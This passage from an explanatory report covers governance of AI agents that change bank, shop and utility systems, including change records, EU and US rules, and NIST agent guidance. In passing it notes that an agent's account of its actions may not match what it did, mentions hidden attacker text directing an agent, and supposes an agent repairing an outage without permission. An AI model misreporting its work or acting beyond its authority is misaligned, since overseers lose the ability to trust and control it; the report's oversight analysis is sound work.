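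The agent may have written a clear explanation of why it skipped the second payment. The bank should keep it because it can show an investigator where to look, but it cannot replace records from other systems. The explanation may not match the command, as the tests by Cartagena and Teixeira showed. It may also leave out the fact that mattered, such as that the agent never checked whether genuine payments can share a number. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, advises companies to treat an agent's account of its actions as a claim, not as evidence, and to keep logs where the agent cannot reach them. He works for a security vendor, but the PocketOS confession supports his advice.

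An auditor also can't check the explanation by running the agent again. The same request may produce a different fix, because models usually pick their words partly at random and because the system has changed since the first run. But if the bank has kept the exact program text, the test data and the settings, the auditor or anyone else can rerun the fix on a copy of the ledger and get the same result each time.

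US auditing standards let an auditor rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if nobody has changed the program since, because ordinary software keeps doing the same thing. When people carry out a control, the auditor tests a sample. An automated reviewer built on a language model is software, but its verdicts can vary, so auditors should sample its decisions as they would a person's.

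### Laws that apply whoever makes the change

Most of the law on infrastructure changes was written for people and ordinary programs, and it does not exempt a company when an agent runs the command.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Does it mention AI? | Does it reach an ordinary shop's agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and users of listed kinds of AI system | Yes | Rarely |
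| NIS2, an EU cyber security directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | Only in its recitals, as a tool for defence | No, unless it also runs a marketplace for other sellers |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU | Not in its rules on changes | No, though its payment provider is covered |
| US financial-reporting controls | Companies with publicly traded securities | No | Only if the shop's owner is such a company |
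| NERC CIP, North American grid security standards | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid and large power stations | No | No |

**DORA** has applied since January 2025 and has the most explicit rules on changes. It requires financial firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change to their computer systems. The detailed rules also require a procedure for abandoning a change or recovering from a failed one, and they require that actions be traceable to the user who took them. If an agent uses an engineer's login, the firm will find it hard to meet the traceability requirement, even if the change itself is correct.

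**NIS2** requires organisations to manage access, keep backups and handle incidents, and makes their senior management responsible for overseeing this. Because it is a directive, the exact duties depend on each country's law. An organisation must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, which leaves little time to work out whether an agent or a person was responsible. A more detailed regulation covers cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces and some other digital businesses. It requires change management but allows emergency changes outside the normal procedure, including an agent's emergency repair of a cloud service, if the organisation documents the result and explains why it could not follow the procedure.

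In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and larger companies also need an auditor's opinion on those controls. The law does not prescribe a procedure for changing software, but auditors look at who can alter the programs that produce the accounts, since an unauthorised edit could falsify them. This includes an agent that can change the bank's ledger program, but not one that only edits the staff canteen's website.

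The **NERC CIP** standards, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, require operators of the more important control systems to authorise and document configuration changes and check that security controls still work afterwards. The standards apply to equipment and software whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes, so a company that connects an agent to grid controls may bring the agent's own computers under the rules. Some requirements make sense only for people, such as the background check, including criminal history, for those with access to the more important systems. The operator can check the engineers who direct the agent, but those checks don't assess the model.

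An ordinary shop subject to none of the five must still follow data protection law when it handles customers' records. Its contract for accepting card payments may also require documented approval and testing of changes to the systems that handle cards.

### The EU AI Act's narrow definition and later start

The AI Act is the only one of the five that regulates these systems because they use AI. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's note on the European Commission's draft guidelines, calls this a narrow gateway because a system must meet several conditions to qualify.

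The Act's recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect equipment or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. They give monitors of water pressure and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres as examples, and exclude components used only for cyber security. An agent that restarts the shop's servers is therefore outside the high-risk rules. On a strict reading, an agent that runs a waterworks' pumps day to day might also be outside them, although its mistakes could do more damage than a faulty pressure monitor. But the Act's definition of a safety component takes into account the danger from a failure, which suggests that the rules do cover the pump agent, so its operator should get legal advice before assuming that it is exempt.

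Cuatrecasas, another law firm, reports that under the draft guidelines a system's class depends on its intended purpose, whether or not a person is involved. Adding an approval step therefore does not take an agent out of the high-risk class. If an operator gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk job, such as controlling fire alarms in a data centre, the Act treats the operator as the provider, with the provider's much heavier duties.

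High-risk systems must record events automatically, and providers and users must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is too short for some audits. If the bank's agent changed the ledger program in January and the auditor examined it the following February, a log kept only for the minimum period would already have been deleted. High-risk systems must also be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people need to understand the system's limits, be able to override or stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too much.

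None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. Lawmakers fixed these dates regardless of when technical standards are ready, so companies should not count on another delay. A system in use before its start date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A waterworks that installs an agent in 2027 and replaces its model in 2028 would have to determine whether the new model counts as a significant design change.

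### NIST's work at the end of 2026

Operators often look to NIST for technical detail on agents, but most of its work on agents is unfinished. Some titles now use the term "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use it for AI.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., October 2026) sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The tenets largely match the zero trust requirements described earlier, such as a separate identity, short-lived access and a tamper-evident log. Under the tenets, each agent should be traceable to whoever launched it. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet.

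NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is further along, but it is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. It defines a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's limits. If an attacker's hidden text directed the agent, the action counts as instructed. A bank using this definition therefore needs to keep a record of what the agent read as well as what it did, so that it can tell whether an action was instructed. The document also covers near-misses, which an ordinary change record would omit because no change took place.

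| NIST work | Status in December 2026 | What an operator can use |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls | Final | General controls for changes, separation of duties and audit records |
| Versions of those controls for single agents and groups of agents | Proposed, with no draft text | Nothing yet |
| Concept paper on agent identity and authorisation | Draft from February | Questions and candidate standards |
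| Ten tenets for agent identity | Published as a blog post | Principles to design by |
| Guide with worked examples | Planned | Nothing yet |
| Report on protecting access tokens | Draft | Advice that may change |
| Key practices for incidents | Version 1.0, voluntary | Definitions and a checklist |

The work in the second row is far from finished. The only overlay text on the page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a January outline for predictive AI. According to the page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the identity project, is still inviting comments and has not yet published a draft project description. NIST therefore has no agent standard yet, so a supplier cannot truthfully advertise an agent as certified to one.

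### What an adequate record contains

The laws above and the failures described earlier already suggest what to store for each change, so an operator does not have to wait for these documents. In the bank's case, the record might look like this.

| Part | What the bank stores | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | The engineer's identity and her exact words | Ticket system |
| Agent and model version | The agent's own identity, the model version, and the harness with its standing instructions | Harness and model provider |
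| Authority | The permission that covered the task, who granted it and when it expired | Access system |
| Evidence used | The files, query results and messages the agent read, with times | Harness |
| Exact action | The full program text before and after, and the commands that installed it | Code store and release system |
| Approval | Who approved which version, and what the screen showed them | Approval system |
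| Result | Test results, and the state of the ledger after the first night | Monitoring system |
| Recovery | The earlier version, the date of the last successful restore test, and any reversal | Backup and release systems |

The last column matters most because the agent supplies none of the entries. If the agent could write the approval field, the record would be no more reliable than the agent's own explanation. The harness runs next to the model, so its entries should go immediately to storage that neither the agent nor the engineer can alter. The approval should also include a fingerprint of the program text, so that anyone can later check that the bank installed the version the second engineer approved.

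The evidence row is the hardest to keep, because an agent may read thousands of lines before it changes one, and some of them will contain customers' details. The bank can store a reference to each file and its version instead of a full copy, as long as it keeps those versions. A much shorter record would be enough for a routine restart of a test server.

### Whether agents need rules of their own

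AWS argues in its security blog that existing security frameworks remain relevant to agents but need extending. *Back to the Future* similarly argues that shared passwords, permanent keys and excessive access are decades-old identity problems, and that established standards already deal with much of them. The Five Eyes agencies also want companies to manage agents within existing frameworks. PocketOS's token, which had too much access, was certainly an ordinary security failure.

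The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, also planned to extend its existing risk framework to agents but found that they needed their own, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. Unlike people, agents can be copied at scale and may exist for only a few seconds. An agent's abilities can also grow while its permissions stay the same, which Kantara calls identity drift.

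The two sides are closer than this suggests, since AWS also wants additions for agents, and Kantara was writing about identity risk, not all of security law. In practice, they divide over whether a given rule allows for an actor that isn't a person. The detailed NIS2 regulation does, because it requires unique identities for systems as well as their users, so an agent can have one without any change to the law. NERC's background checks don't, and neither does a company policy that requires "an employee" to approve changes.

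The duties to record changes, approve them and separate the roles involved still work well when an agent makes the change. But the terms they rely on, especially "user", "author" and "independent", need rewriting, and so do the tests that auditors use for automated controls. This would take less work than a new law for agents, but regulators would have to do it rule by rule. Until they do, each company's auditor will decide what complies, and two auditors may well disagree about whether an automated reviewer can approve a change.

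### Keeping data recoverable while erasing it

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to be able to restore personal data after an incident. It also gives people the right, in many cases, to have their data erased without undue delay, and the company normally has a month to tell them what it has done. Backups help a company restore data but also make that data harder to erase.

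Suppose the online shop keeps nightly backups for 90 days. On 3 March a customer asks for erasure, and the agent removes her from the live database. On 20 March the shop finds that another error has been corrupting orders since 2 March, so it restores the copy from 1 March. This puts the customer back in the database, and she may get a marketing email. To prevent this, the shop can keep a list of erased customers' ID numbers outside the backups and erase those customers again after any restore, before it reopens.

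After a company erases a customer's data, copies remain in its old backups until they expire. The UK's data protection regulator accepts some delay if the company puts the data beyond use in the meantime, but this doesn't justify keeping backups forever. With ordinary backups, the retention period limits both how long the company can wait to reverse an error and how long erased data remains. A shop that keeps backups for 90 days can recover from an error it notices 90 days late, but it also holds erased data for up to 90 days. Cutting the period to 30 days removes the customer's data sooner, but the shop can then no longer use its backups to recover from an error it finds after 45 days.

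Encryption can separate the two periods. The shop encrypts each customer's records with a different key. To erase a customer, it removes her key from use, which makes her data unreadable in every backup at once. The shop might keep the backups for 90 days but hold the removed key in a locked store for only seven, so that an engineer can restore it if the agent erased the wrong customer. The key is then destroyed permanently, and the agent should not be able to destroy it sooner. The method works only if no other copy of the key survives, and it does not erase details that the agent has copied into its memory or a log.

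The same problem is harder to solve in the audit log, because nobody is supposed to be able to change it. In a log chained by hashes, deleting a customer's name from an old entry breaks the chain. The shop should therefore log a random customer number and keep the matching name in a separate table, where it can delete the name. A hash of the customer's email address would be a poor substitute for the random number, since anyone who guesses the address can compute the same hash. The right to erasure does not cover data that the law requires a company to keep, such as invoices for the tax authorities, so an agent told to "delete everything about this customer" should keep those records.

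### A wrong change with complete paperwork

The bank described earlier could follow its procedure at every step and still end up with a wrong ledger. In this scenario, the log names both the engineer and the agent. The agent tests its fix on a month of payments, a second engineer approves it, the release system installs exactly that version, and a recent backup is ready. But the test month happens to contain no genuine payments with the same number. Two weeks later, two customers' payments share a number, so the program skips the second and the ledger is wrong.

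The record still helps an investigator see what the test data lacked, find every payment that the program skipped and add them back within hours. But it did not prevent the error, and a clean audit would not have predicted it. Auditors mainly check whether the bank carried out its controls, and they check only a sample. An auditor who checks only that an automated reviewer's approvals exist will not find the wrong ones. If 5 percent of the approvals are wrong, even an auditor who examines 25 of them and recognises every mistake will find none about 28 percent of the time (0.95^25 ≈ 0.28).

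Conversely, an agent that repairs a payment outage at night without permission may save a bank a great deal of money but leave it with a breach to report. To learn whether its controls make changes safer, the bank would need to know how many fully approved changes it later had to reverse, a figure auditors seldom ask for.
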